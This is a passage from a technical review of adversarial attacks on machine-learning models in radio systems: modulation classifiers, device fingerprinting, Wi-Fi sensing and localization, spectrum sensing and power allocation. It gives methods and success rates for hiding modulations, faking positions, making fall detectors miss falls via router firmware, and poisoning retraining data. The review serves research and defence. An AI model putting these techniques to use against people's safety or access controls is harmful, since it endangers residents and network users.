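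| Modulation | Distance to nearest boundary | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy with perturbation | Bit errors at high SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.00 | 100% | 76% | None |
| QPSK | 0.71 | 99.6% | 7% | None |
| PAM4 (four amplitudes) | 0.45 | 100% | 9.6% | Very few or none |
| 8PSK | 0.38 | 98.6% | 1.7% | Very few or none |
| 16-QAM | 0.32 | 48% | 37.6% | Many more than normal |
| 64-QAM | 0.15 | 52.6% | 37.6% | Many more than normal |
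| GFSK (frequency modulation) | – | 100% | 2% | None |
| CPFSK (frequency modulation) | – | 100% | 96.3% | None |

With QPSK and 8PSK, the classifier nearly always failed and the message still got through. The attack worked less well for the sender with the two QAM formats. The classifier was right only about half the time on these without an attack, so the perturbation had little room to lower its accuracy, and it caused the most bit errors. Fast Wi-Fi and cellular links rely on these dense formats when the signal is strong, so a sender might have to give up speed to hide its modulation.

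Hameed and colleagues then made the search take bit errors into account. One version maximises L − λB, where L is the interceptor's loss, B is the receiver's bit error rate, and λ sets how heavily errors count. Another version starts from the gradient g of the interceptor's loss and removes the part that would increase bit errors:

g′ = g − (g · d)d.

Here d is the unit vector along which the bit error rate rises fastest. A small step along g′ raises the interceptor's loss while leaving the bit error rate roughly unchanged. The bit error rate has no ordinary gradient, because a tiny change to the signal usually flips no bits, so the sender has to estimate d by adding many random changes and decoding the result each time. This would be slow in a working radio. At SNRs of 12 dB and above, both versions misled the interceptor about as well as plain PGD and caused fewer bit errors, provided λ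 was large. For 64-QAM, bit errors were still much more common than without a perturbation.

Stronger error correction solved this problem. With a code that sends two bits for every bit of data, 64-QAM had no bit errors at SNRs of 16 dB and above when the sender used the first version with a large λ. But the link then carries a quarter less data than with the original code.

The interceptor can also improve its classifier. Hameed and colleagues retrained it on signals at 21 noise levels, starting with the cleanest and gradually adding noisier ones. Its accuracy then exceeded 60% even against an idealised attacker who knew the noise in advance. The sender could respond with a larger perturbation, but only by accepting more bit errors or a slower code. How much reliability or speed the sender must give up to hide a modulation therefore depends on how well the interceptor has trained its classifier,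 which the sender usually doesn't know.

### Perturbations sent between real radios

Sandler and colleagues used software-defined radios to test whether crafted perturbations work after transmission. Their classifier was a ResNet, a deep network with connections that skip some layers. It reached 82.5% accuracy on RadioML signals with signal-to-noise ratios above 10 dB, and 51.2% at 0 dB. The same design reached more than 99% accuracy on their second dataset, whose messages are known.

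Sandler and colleagues needed perturbations that a radio could add in real time. At ten million samples per second, a new window of 1,024 samples begins about every 0.1 ms, and their version of PGD takes 50 gradient steps per window. They therefore computed the perturbations in advance, so the radio only has to add them to its signal. Some were universal, and others were specific to one modulation, which a sender can use because it knows its own modulation. The modulation-specific perturbations lowered accuracy more than the universal ones. During the computation, they also rotated the example signals by random angles, which they found crucial for making the perturbations work over the air.

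The radios operated at 5 GHz with a bandwidth of 10 MHz. They were 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 m) apart with a clear line of sight, and one further test at 16 feet had no line of sight. A cable synchronised the two radios' clocks. For the RadioML tests, Sandler and colleagues transmitted only signals labelled with SNRs above 25 dB.

The perturbations survived transmission under these conditions. At 4 feet, accuracy on perturbed signals was 3.7% lower than in software, a slightly smaller drop than for clean signals. If the channel had destroyed the perturbation, accuracy on perturbed signals would have risen towards the clean result. Over the range of distances, the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB, but accuracy changed by less than 1%. In open space, a signal weakens by 12 dB when the distance quadruples, so distance alone could account for the weaker signal. The perturbation travels with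 the sender's signal, so both weaken by the same amount and the PSR stays constant.

The message also largely survived a perturbation 14 dB below the signal, which caused only slightly more bit errors than equally strong noise. Simulations gave a similar result, and the difference was clearest at high SNRs. Sandler and colleagues suggest that the repeating pattern may interfere with the signal, or that changes which confuse the classifier also tend to make decoding harder.

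Noise weakened the perturbations more than distance did. In a separate simulation, Sandler and colleagues added noise after the perturbation. As the noise grew, the universal and class-specific perturbations lost all their effect. PGD's perturbations, computed for each signal, still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation, but a radio can't compute them in time. A perturbation 14 dB below the signal is 11 dB above the noise when the SNR is 25 dB, but only as strong as the noise when the SNR is 14 dB. The attack's success over a few metres therefore doesn't show that it would work against a distant interceptor that receives a noisy signal.

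In the last test, a separate transmitter sent the perturbation. Only two radios were available, so one sent the perturbation while the other sent and received the RadioML signals through two antennas. Random delays kept the two transmissions from lining up in time. The attack was moderately less effective than when the sender added the perturbation itself. Sandler and colleagues call this approach "smart jamming" and suggest that one well-equipped drone could use it to hide the signals of a swarm.

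The cable made this test easier than a real third-party attack. Without it, a frequency offset of one part in a million at 5 GHz would rotate the perturbation by about half a circle relative to the signal within one window. The random angles used in computing the perturbation account for a fixed rotation, but not for one that continues through the window. With a linear classifier, such a rotation would leave the perturbation with at most 62% of its effect. Sandler and colleagues could not measure bit errors in this test because they used RadioML signals. Their only evidence that the message survives comes from perturbations transmitted by the legitimate sender.

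A sender can also alter its signal with a filter instead of adding a perturbation. *Hacking the Waveform* (Restuccia et al., 2020) describes FIRNet, a network trained to find such filters for attacks on both modulation recognition and transmitter identification, and includes tests on real radios. A filter distorts a signal much as a path with reflections does, so a receiver that already corrects for its channel may be able to undo the distortion. FIRNet also learns from the target classifier's output, which a hostile interceptor would not normally reveal. An attacker would instead need a copy of the classifier or some visible reaction, such as a jammer starting to transmit.

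### Attacks on device fingerprints

In transmitter identification, an intruder often wants a system to accept its radio as a particular authorised device. This requires a targeted attack, whereas a sender hiding its modulation needs only a wrong label. The intruder's hardware also distorts everything it transmits, including the perturbation, so the intruder has to compensate for its own radio's fingerprint as well as imitate that of the authorised device.

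Ma and colleagues attacked LoRa identification digitally by changing the spectrogram, a map of the signal's energy over time and frequency. A remote attacker can't set each cell of that map separately. The time segments used to build a spectrogram usually overlap, so changing the waveform at one moment changes several columns, and some altered spectrograms can't be produced by any waveform. The attacker would have to compute the perturbation for the waveform itself, which might weaken the attack.

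The universal perturbation, which made every packet seem to come from one device, would defeat a system that tracks devices, but it would help an intruder gain access only if that device were authorised. The message would probably survive, because LoRa receivers can decode signals weaker than the noise. It is therefore likely to be easier for a LoRa sender than for a 16-QAM sender to deceive the classifier and still communicate.

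### Backdoors in modulation classifiers

A backdoor gives the attacker more control over the label, but a remote attacker can use it only if the model still recognises the trigger after the path and the receiver have changed it. In the phase-rotation backdoor from the earlier example, the path to the receiver also rotates the signal, by an angle the attacker may not know. A classifier trained on randomly rotated signals, as Sandler and colleagues' was, would probably learn to ignore the trigger. The physical triggers in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) must also remain recognisable after these changes.

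## Attacks on Wi-Fi sensing and positioning

A modulation classifier and the intended receiver both process the whole waveform, so a perturbation that misleads the classifier often harms the receiver too. A Wi-Fi sensing model uses only the CSI, which the receiver estimates from the preamble, while the message travels in the rest of the packet, the *payload*. An attacker can therefore alter the model's whole input by changing only the preamble, which takes up a few microseconds of each packet. This can still disrupt reception, because the receiver also needs the CSI to decode the payload.

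### From CSI to an activity, identity or position

To recognise activities, a receiver estimates the CSI from successive packets and stacks the estimates in order. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes of University College London attack NTU-Fi, among other public datasets. Each NTU-Fi example contains 85,500 amplitudes, covering 3 antenna channels, 114 subcarriers and 250 moments in time.

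Changes in the received signal over time reveal movement. When a reflected path changes length by one wavelength, its phase shifts by one full cycle relative to the fixed paths, and the amplitude of the combined signal rises and falls once. Someone walking directly away from both radios at 0.5 m/s lengthens the path by about 1 m per second, which at 5 GHz gives roughly 17 cycles per second. A fall produces a short burst of fast cycles followed by stillness. Some models process the sequence step by step, while others first convert it into a map of energy over time and frequency, which they process as an image. An identity model learns from the same kind of sequence how one person's walk differs from another's.

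Positioning can work from a single CSI estimate. Each spot in a room has its own pattern of strong and weak subcarriers, and a model can learn to match this "fingerprint" to coordinates. *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used two antennas and 56 subcarriers, so its models estimated a position on the floor plan from 112 amplitudes.

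### What the sender of a packet can change

If the sender multiplies the preamble's value X on one subcarrier by a factor γ, the receiver gets hγX. It divides by the X it expects and estimates the channel as γh instead of h.

A sender with one antenna multiplies every receiving antenna's channel estimate by the same factor γ, which cancels in the ratio between any two antennas: γh₁/γh₂ = h₁/h₂. A model that used only these ratios would be unaffected. An access point that measures direction from the phase differences between its antennas would also still find the true direction.

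The effect on the message depends on what the sender does with the payload. If the sender leaves a payload symbol u unchanged, the receiver gets hu, divides by the false estimate γh and recovers u/γ. This has little effect on QPSK, because dividing by a positive number never moves a point into another quadrant. In 16-QAM, I and Q take the levels −3, −1, 1 and 3, with boundaries at −2, 0 and 2, so errors begin when γ falls below 0.5 or rises above 1.5. For 64-QAM, the limits are about 0.83 and 1.17.

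If the sender multiplies the payload by the same γ, the factor cancels and the receiver recovers u exactly, apart from noise. Xiao and colleagues use this cancellation in FooLoc, where a device attacks the system that locates it. For example, an attacker outside a building could appear to be inside the area where the access point allows connections.

### FooLoc

FooLoc's attacker can't see the CSI that the access point estimates, so, like RAFA's attacker, it listens to the access point's beacons and relies on the channel being similar in both directions. It records a set of CSI amplitudes at its own location and searches for factors that, on average over the set, move the model's position estimates as close as possible to a chosen false position. The search penalises large jumps between the factors for neighbouring subcarriers and keeps every factor between 0.85 and 1.15. The PSR therefore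 can't exceed 20 log₁₀ 0.15, or −16.5 dB.

Xiao and colleagues first tested the attack on recorded CSI from a 12 m by 18 m meeting room. They trained two localization networks on 10,000 measurements from 40 spots and attacked from 40 other spots nearby. The attack succeeded 73.0% of the time when the goal was a particular false position and 93.4% when the goal was just a large enough error. In over-the-air tests with software-defined radios, the rates were 71.6% and 99.5%. In both cases, the change had about 1.6% of the signal's power (a PSR of about −18 dB).

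FooLoc's attacker has several advantages over a separate transmitter. It controls the signal that the access point measures, knows its own true position, and can stand still while it computes the factors. In most of the tests, it also had the model's weights. If it moves, it has to record new CSI and recompute the factors.

### A compromised router

The sender can also be a compromised router. In *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker installs malicious firmware on a router so that a user's device estimates false CSI from the router's packets. The paper suggests that an attacker could make an elderly-care system label a fall as watching television, or get past a door that recognises people by their CSI.

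The router scales only the preamble, so large factors would cause packet loss. Li and colleagues search for small ones by adapting the Carlini & Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that produces the desired label. They don't know in advance what the user will be doing, so they compute one set of factors for many CSI examples. Furniture and neighbouring Wi-Fi devices weakened the attack in early trials, so Li and colleagues added simulated fading and hardware noise to the search.

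Li and colleagues ran experiments with 35 volunteers at three universities over three months. The attack succeeded in 90.47% of cases against activity recognition and 83.83% against user authentication. They consider both white-box and black-box attackers. White-box access is plausible if the user has downloaded a public pre-trained model, but an attacker against a privately trained model would need a surrogate.

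Other researchers alter preambles to protect people from unwanted sensing. *Privacy Protection in WiFi Sensing via CSI Fuzzing* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes modifying the preamble's known symbols to hide the CSI.

### Relays and separate transmitters

An attacker who controls neither the router nor the receiver can still add a signal path between them. A *full-duplex* radio receives and transmits on the same channel at the same time, so it can act as a relay that repeats the router's signal as it arrives. The receiver then estimates H + h₁gh₂, where H is the channel without the relay, h₁ is the channel from the router to the relay, h₂ is the channel from the relay to the receiver, and g is the relay's gain. The attacker can rotate the phase of g to imitate a reflection from a moving object. WiAdv (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses full-duplex radios to fake gestures.

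A relay avoids two problems RAFA was built to overcome. It repeats the preamble whenever the router sends one, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the timing. If the relay uses one oscillator to receive and retransmit, it also adds no frequency offset of its own. The payload takes the same extra path as the preamble, so an ordinary receiver can correct for that path if the relay's delay is short. But the relay has to cancel its own transmission, which is far stronger at its antenna than the signal it repeats.

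Relays can also protect privacy. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues describe PhyCloak, an earlier full-duplex relay that obscures movement from unauthorised sensors while letting one chosen sensor keep working. That sensor must be next to the relay, and the design handles only single-antenna links.

An attacker that transmits its own signal must cope with an unknown channel, delay and phase. WiIntruder, the system in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024), uses universal perturbations against user authentication and breathing monitors. It tunes them with particle swarm optimisation, a search method, so that they still work despite synchronisation errors and the effects of the radio channel. It also switches at random among perturbations from a generative network, which makes the attack harder to recognise.

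| Method | CSI at the model | What the attacker needs | Effect on the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attack | H + δ, with any δ | Access to the receiver's software | None |
| Altered preamble | γH | Control of the sender's waveform | Small errors, or almost none if the payload is scaled too |
| Relay | H + h₁gh₂ | A full-duplex radio within range | Usually small |
| Separate transmitter | H + hv | A radio and an estimate of its channel h | Interference if the signal continues into the payload |

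### How GRAW computes its perturbations

In September 2026, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues presented GRAW, an attempt to alter preambles without knowing the sensing model. It is intended for residents, who would use their own router to disrupt a device that secretly recognises activities. A compromised router could use the same method against a fall detector.

The usual attacks calculate a gradient from the CSI for a whole activity, which lasts several seconds. But an attacker using a router has to alter each preamble before the activity is over. The attacker also doesn't know when the hidden model's input window begins, how long it is or how often the device takes a measurement, so a perturbation that concentrates its power at certain moments can miss the window altogether.

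GRAW does the slow computation in advance. Kim and colleagues train a recurrent network as a surrogate on labelled CSI from the activities they want to hide. They then apply the fast gradient method to complete recordings to compute a reference perturbation for each. They train a second network to imitate these perturbations from only the five most recent CSI estimates, which cover about a tenth of a second.

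The training method is *generative adversarial imitation learning*. As in a generative adversarial network, the second network learns to produce pairs of CSI and perturbation that a discriminator can't distinguish from the reference pairs. A simpler method, *behavioural cloning*, trains the network to copy each reference perturbation directly, but it did worse when the environment changed. When the training recordings had no direct path between the radios but the test rooms did, GRAW needed a PSR of −3 dB to remove 75% of the target's accuracy. Cloning needed +3 dB, which is four times the power.

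The network proposes a separate change for every receiving antenna, which the router can't produce. GRAW therefore uses the closest change it can make,

b = X(h · a)/‖h‖²,

where h lists the channels to the antennas, a lists the desired changes and b is the addition to the preamble value X. Suppose X = 1, h = (1, 0.5) and a = (0.3, −0.3). Then b = 0.12, and the CSI changes by (0.12, 0.06), so the second antenna's estimate moves in the wrong direction. This limitation cost less than might be expected. To halve the target's accuracy, GRAW needed at most 1.9 dB more power than an imaginary attacker with a separate preamble for each antenna. To reduce accuracy to chance, it needed only about 0.1 dB more.

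In the last step, the router scales each perturbation using the average strength of the previous ones, to keep the PSR near its target. The calculation takes 0.6 ms on an ordinary processor, well within the 20 ms between updates.

### GRAW's results on recorded CSI

Most of the tests applied the perturbations to recorded CSI. Kim and colleagues used two public datasets and one of their own. Together these covered five environments, and each dataset included five or six activities. One of the seven target models had the same design as the surrogate. The others included recurrent networks, a convolutional network, a transformer (the type of network used in most language models) and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. GRAW was the only remote method in the comparison that reduced all seven models to the accuracy of random guessing.

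The attack affected some activities much more than others. At a PSR of −3 dB, one model missed nearly every fall but still recognised running fairly often. On the researchers' own dataset, most of the altered sequences were classified as "turn". Universal perturbations also tend to favour a few labels, although GRAW, unlike them, computes a new perturbation every 20 ms.

Kim and colleagues also compared GRAW with the method of Li and colleagues, which assumes that the attacker knows the target's window length and sampling rate. Kim's team resampled the input and adapted the method for several antennas, so the comparison doesn't show how the original would have performed under its own conditions.

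### GRAW over the air

The over-the-air test used two software-defined radios, each with two antennas, in one room. At a PSR of −4 dB, GRAW's success rate was over 50%, and 99.7% of the 1,000-byte packets arrived intact. Kim and colleagues define success rate as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes, (A₀ − A)/A₀. If a model was right 90% of the time before the attack, a success rate of 50% means it was still right 45% of the time during the attack. Random guessing among five activities would be right 20% of the time, which for the same model corresponds to a success rate of 78%.

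A perturbation with a PSR of −4 dB is fairly strong. The paper measures the ratio in amplitude, so under the usual conversion the perturbation has 10^(−4/20) = 0.63 of the preamble's amplitude, or about 40% of its power. GRAW's perturbation lasts only as long as the preamble, however, so it adds little to the packet's total energy. FooLoc's changes were 14 dB weaker, but that attack had an easier task and usually had access to the model's weights.

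An average change of 0.63 exceeds the 0.5 limit for 16-QAM, so the 99.7% delivery rate is plausible for QPSK but probably wouldn't hold for Wi-Fi's faster modes. Scaling the payload as FooLoc does should avoid much of this loss.

The attack needed a power of −2 dB relative to the preamble, or 63% of the preamble's power, to reduce the model to random guessing. When the two antennas carried separate data, packet delivery had already fallen to 96.3% at −3 dB. When both antennas carried the same data, packets still arrived reliably at +2 dB, but this mode gives up the extra speed of a second stream. The 99.7% delivery rate and the reduction to random guessing come from different power levels. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that strong attacks noticeably degrade the link and recommend running GRAW only when needed.

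Packet delivery was a better measure than bit errors here. At −4 dB, about 3 bits in 10,000 were wrong, but the errors were concentrated in a few packets with a badly wrong channel estimate. Some of these packets had nearly half their bits wrong, as random data would. If the errors had been spread evenly, only about 9% of the 8,000-bit packets would have arrived intact.

### What "zero-knowledge" leaves assumed

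Kim and colleagues use "zero-knowledge" to mean that the attacker knows nothing about the target's model, input window or sampling rate, but the attacker still needs a good deal of other information. Somebody has to train the surrogate on labelled recordings of the activities that the target recognises. In most tests, the surrogate's data came from the same dataset as the target's, so the two shared rooms and equipment. The tests with and without a direct path are the exception, but they take their different environments from a single dataset. Kim and colleagues also expect the residents to switch GRAW on when they want protection, which signals to the router when an activity is happening.

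The router also needs recent CSI, which it measures from a packet sent by the sensing device, assuming that the channel is the same in both directions. It cannot measure the channel to a hidden receiver that never transmits. The altered preamble would multiply that receiver's CSI by the same factors, but GRAW would have computed those factors for another device's channel, and its effect on such a receiver is untested.

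GRAW also works only if the sensing device takes its CSI from the preamble alone. It leaves the payload unaltered, so a receiver that has decoded a packet correctly could divide the received payload by the decoded symbols to get the true channel. This method wouldn't work against FooLoc, which alters both the preamble and the payload.

The largest assumption is that the attacker controls the router's physical layer. Kim and colleagues say that ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not let software alter the preamble, and that even the open-source router systems OpenWrt and DD-WRT do not provide access to it. They used a software-defined radio and suggest that manufacturers build the ability to alter the preamble into future routers. Li and colleagues, by contrast, name the same two systems as a way to spread malicious firmware that alters preambles. If Kim and colleagues are right about the chips, an attacker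 who replaced a router's operating system would still need to modify the radio chip's firmware or install different hardware. That would make the attack much harder to carry out than an ordinary router compromise.

### Digital attacks on five models

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes digitally attacked five neural network designs, ranging from a simple fully connected network to a transformer. Two of their four datasets cover activities and two cover identities. The NTU-Fi recordings were made in a laboratory, while the CSI-Bench recordings come from consumer devices in ordinary buildings.

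They ran each attack with and without physical constraints. The constrained version smooths the perturbation across neighbouring subcarriers and over time, and correlates the changes across antennas as in the clean CSI. It also penalises altered examples that differ statistically from real ones. The table gives average success rates in percent. The white-box and transfer results are averages over PSRs of −40, −20, −10 and −5 dB, while the universal perturbations all had a PSR of −10 dB.

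| Attack | Activity, NTU-Fi | Activity, CSI-Bench | Identity, NTU-Fi | Identity, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5 | 75.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| White-box, constrained | 27.1 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Universal | 59.1 | 72.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| Universal, constrained | 30.3 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Transfer from another model | 8.8 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Transfer, constrained | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

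Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identity models are inherently more resistant to attack than activity models. Their experiment can't establish this, because the attacks on activity models could cause any error, while those on identity models had to produce a particular wrong person, which is usually harder. Li and colleagues' 83.83% success rate in attacking user authentication also casts doubt on the conclusion, although their models and data were different.

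The simplest network is probably also less robust than its score suggests. On NTU-Fi activities, white-box attacks on it succeeded only 4.2% of the time on average, with little variation between settings, while universal perturbations succeeded 34.3% of the time and perturbations made for other models 7.5%. The universal attack set its power by the dataset's average signal rather than each example's, which may explain part of the gap. But the white-box search probably also failed to find the worst case, as PGD did in Sandler and colleagues' tests.

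The transfer results are much weaker than GRAW's. Even at −5 dB, transferred perturbations succeeded on only 14.5% and 22.1% of activity examples in the two datasets. This may be because GRAW's single gradient step depends less on the details of its surrogate than Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's 30-step search does. But the two studies also use different models and measures of success, so this explanation would need a direct test.

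### Whether simulated limits can show that digital tests overstate the threat

The constraints cut the success rate of white-box attacks on activity recognition by about half on NTU-Fi and three quarters on CSI-Bench. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that results from unconstrained digital attacks greatly overstate the danger from real transmissions. They acknowledge that their constraints are a stand-in for the radio channel and that they have not checked them against over-the-air attacks.

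The constraints mostly describe natural changes in the room. Such changes affect neighbouring subcarriers together, but a router can alter one subcarrier alone because it sets each γ separately, and it can set new values for the next packet. The constrained results are therefore best read as the success of an attacker who wants the CSI to look natural. The simulation rules out other options that are open to an attacker who doesn't need it to.

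In other respects the simulation makes the attack too easy. Its white-box attack can use the whole CSI sequence, including parts a real attacker would have to alter before the movement happened. The simulation doesn't require a single-antenna router's factors to be the same at every receiving antenna. It also leaves out synchronisation errors and the receiver's automatic gain control. A real attack could therefore do better or worse than the constrained figure.

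Part of the drop may also come from an imperfect search. Every constrained perturbation is also allowed in the unconstrained test, so a perfect search would do at least as well without the constraints. On CSI-Bench identities, however, the constraints raised the success rate from 2.2% to 5.4%. The algorithm also reapplies its smoothing at each of 100 steps, which can remove detail that a single pass would have kept. A search designed for the constraints might recover some of the lost success.

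Direct comparisons suggest that the gap between digital and over-the-air tests is small when the attacker controls the sender. GRAW needed at most 1.9 dB more power than the digital attacks in the same study to reach success rates of 50% and 80%, and its over-the-air results followed the same trend as its results on recordings. FooLoc's success rates were also similar in the two kinds of test, although the tests used different equipment. In both attacks, the perturbation travels with the signal it alters, so the two arrive synchronised and through the same channel.

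A separate transmitter has neither advantage, and digital tests probably overstate its chances of success by more. RAFA, for example, did much less damage to FIRE when it ignored the attacker's channel. Measuring the overstatement would require attacking the same sensing model both digitally and from a separate radio, with equal perturbation power at the receiver.

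## Attacks on spectrum access, power allocation and network control

A radio that shares a band with licensed users must listen for a short sensing period before it transmits, label the channel busy or free, and send data only if it finds the channel free. An attacker who makes a free channel look busy can silence the radio without interfering with its data. Neural networks can also decide how much power each user gets, where a beam points and whether a cell stays switched on. An outside transmitter's chances of manipulating these decisions depend largely on how much of the model's input comes from received radio signals.

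### Making a free channel look busy

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) simulated a radio that shares a channel with another transmitter, which sends in bursts. The radio divides time into slots. It senses the channel at the start of each slot and sends data if it finds the channel free. If the data arrive, the receiver ends the slot with a short acknowledgement. The radio's neural network uses the ten most recent power readings to label the current slot busy or idle. The earlier readings help because the other transmitter, once active, continues until it has nothing left to send.

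The attacker first has to learn the timing of the slots. It can recognise acknowledgements without decoding them, because they are short, follow a data transmission and precede a silence. The gap between two acknowledgements is always a whole number of slots. If the attacker observes gaps of 20, 30 and 50 ms, it divides the two longer gaps by the shortest. Both divisions leave a remainder of 10 ms, which is the slot length.

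The attacker then trains a network on its own power readings, using the presence or absence of an acknowledgement as the label. This network differs from the target in that its readings come from another location and it predicts whether the radio's next transmission would succeed. Whenever it predicts success, the attacker transmits during the sensing period. The radio measures the extra power, classifies the channel as busy and does not transmit.

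Without an attack, the radio transmitted successfully in 95 of 96 idle slots (98.96%). Under attack, it succeeded in only three (3.13%). An earlier paper on the same attack, *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019), reports that 75% of attempted transmissions still succeeded. That fits three successes in four attempts, so the radio had almost stopped transmitting. Jamming the data periods with the same energy reduced successful transmissions only to 41.67% of idle slots, because data periods are much longer and the energy did not cover all of them. This advantage over jamming depends on the slot design, since a longer sensing period would take more energy to attack.

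The attack uses a neural network to choose when to transmit, but it does not need a crafted waveform. In the simulated layout, the other transmitter's signal reaches the radio with about ten times the power of the noise, so a busy reading is about 11 times the noise power and an idle one is about equal to it. The attacker only has to add enough power to make up the difference, and plain noise would be enough. By the noise test, this is well-timed jamming of the sensing period, and Sagduyu and colleagues also describe it as jamming. A simple detector that compares the power with a fixed threshold would make the same mistake, so the weakness lies more in listening before transmitting than in using a neural network to do it.

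The experiment used no real radios, and "over-the-air" in the title refers to the attacker's route. A real attacker would have to act very quickly. On a small embedded processor, the radio's network took 0.31 ms to classify one slot, and the attacker's network takes about as long. To use a reading from the current sensing period, the attacker has to listen, predict and transmit before that period ends. Otherwise it has to predict from earlier slots alone.

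### Corrupting the next round of training

The same transmissions can also poison the radio's training data. Sagduyu and colleagues simulated an attacker that transmitted only during the sensing periods of the retraining phase. After retraining, the radio successfully used 87.27% of idle slots, although the attacker had stopped transmitting. If the attacker resumed transmitting during sensing, the figure fell to 2.72%. If it instead jammed the data periods, the figure fell to 37.27%.

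The paper assumes that the radio can label its training examples with the true state of the channel. An attacked example therefore pairs a strong reading with the label "idle", which blurs the boundary the network is supposed to learn. A deployed radio would need some other source of labels, and the damage would depend on whether the attacker could make that source produce wrong labels too.

Retraining had little benefit in this simulation. When the other transmitter moved twice as far away and the radio kept its old network, the radio wrongly labelled 4.63% of idle slots as busy and missed 1.53% of busy ones. The corrupted update reduced its successful use by about 12 percentage points. A radio that retrains only after its accuracy has clearly fallen would give the attacker fewer opportunities and, under these conditions, lose little performance.

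### Power allocation from users' positions

A massive MIMO base station has to divide its power among the users it serves at once. More power for one user means more interference for the others. For user k, the ratio of signal to interference and noise is

SINRₖ = ρₖaₖ / (Σᵢ ρᵢbᵢₖ + σ²),

where ρₖ is the user's power, aₖ is the strength of the path to that user, bᵢₖ is how strongly user i's signal interferes with user k, and σ² is the noise. A conventional program can search for the powers that maximise the product of all users' ratios, subject to a limit on each base station's total. A neural network can learn to estimate the result directly.

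In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021) attacked power-allocation networks in simulation. The system has four cells, each with a 100-antenna base station, five users and a power limit of 500 mW. Each cell has a neural network that takes the map coordinates of all 20 users (40 numbers) as input, rather than radio measurements, and outputs the powers of that cell's five users.

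The attacker shifts every coordinate by up to ε metres, in the direction that raises the sum of the five powers. The attack succeeds if the sum exceeds 500 mW, which makes the allocation infeasible. At ε = 0.2, a user's position shifts by at most 28 cm (√2 × 0.2 m). Manoj and colleagues tested 500 sets of positions for which the networks gave feasible answers without an attack. They attacked two network designs, with about 7,000 and about 202,000 parameters, and tested two methods of combining the antennas. Maximal ratio strengthens each user's signal, and M-MMSE also suppresses interference.

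The table gives the share of infeasible answers. In the last column, the attacker computed the shifts on the small network and used them against the large one.

| Antenna method and network | Shift per user | Random shifts | White-box PGD | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal ratio, small | 57 cm | 5% | 67% | – |
| Maximal ratio, large | 28 cm | 9% | 85% | 25% |
| Maximal ratio, large | 57 cm | 22% | – | 59% |
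| M-MMSE, small | 28 cm | 7% | 63% | – |
| M-MMSE, large | 28 cm | 8% | 90% | 9% |
| M-MMSE, large | 57 cm | 14% | – | 13% |

The random shifts are a good control because they are the same size as the crafted ones. Against the large maximal-ratio network, crafted shifts of only 14 cm made 47% of answers infeasible, more than twice as many as random shifts four times as long. The direction of a shift clearly matters, even though the test used only 40 inputs. The transferred attack also did better than random shifts on this network, but not on the M-MMSE network.

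Infeasibility is a sensitive measure of harm, because a small error can push an allocation over the 500 mW limit. If every base station multiplies all its powers by the same factor c > 1, the signal and interference both grow by c while the noise stays the same, so every user's ratio of signal to interference plus noise improves. The best allocation must therefore use the full 500 mW in at least one cell, and a network trained on such allocations will often work close to the limit. Allocations of 501 mW and 900 mW also count as the same failure, although a base station could scale either back to 500 mW before using it. The power might then still be divided poorly among the users, but measuring that harm would require comparing their data rates with and without the attack.

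Manoj and colleagues suggest delivering the false positions by imitating satellite-navigation signals near the users. The attacker would then transmit to the users' navigation receivers rather than to the base station. It would have to shift the measured positions of 20 users by 14 to 57 cm, each in a chosen direction. The algorithm also computes a separate set of false positions for each of the four networks, but each user would report only one position. Ordinary satellite positioning is often wrong by several metres, far more than the shifts in the experiment, so natural errors might produce many infeasible answers without an attacker. An attacker who can edit the stored positions is a more plausible threat.

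An attacker using universal perturbations would at least not need to know where the users are. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) reports success rates of up to 60% for white-box attacks and 40% for black-box attacks. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022) later tested adversarial training as a defence, and *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) tested a network that cleans the input. RAFA's attack on FIRE's channel predictor suggests that a power-allocation model would be easier to attack by radio if it used measured channels instead of map positions.

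### Beam prediction

A base station with narrow beams must find the one that points towards a new phone. Trying every beam takes time, so a neural network can predict the best one from the signal strengths measured on a few of them. As in spectrum sensing, the inputs are power readings, which an attacker can raise by transmitting. If the attacker's signal arrives with the same power as the beam under test, the total power rises by 3 dB on average. A transmission timed to the measurement of a weak beam could make that beam look strong, and the phone would get a poor connection.

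Lowering the best beam's reading is much harder than raising one, because the attacker would have to cancel the beam's wave at the phone with a signal of the right amplitude and phase. Noise may not be enough to raise a reading, because cellular phones measure the strength of a known reference sequence, which partly rejects unrelated signals. The attacker would do better to copy that sequence. Any interference during the measurements could lead to a bad choice of beam, so an experiment would have to compare a crafted pattern of additions across the beams with random additions of equal power.

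### How an Open RAN application gets its data

An Open RAN network has two controllers that can run other companies' software. The faster one hosts xApps and makes decisions within 10 ms to 1 second. The slower one hosts *rApps*, which act over one second to several hours.

An xApp has no antenna, so it relies on measurements that the base station sends to the controller. The controller stores these in a database, which xApps read through a common programming interface called the *shared data layer*. Some xApps can also write to the database, so one might convert raw samples into an image that another classifies. The controller sends the resulting decision back to the base station.

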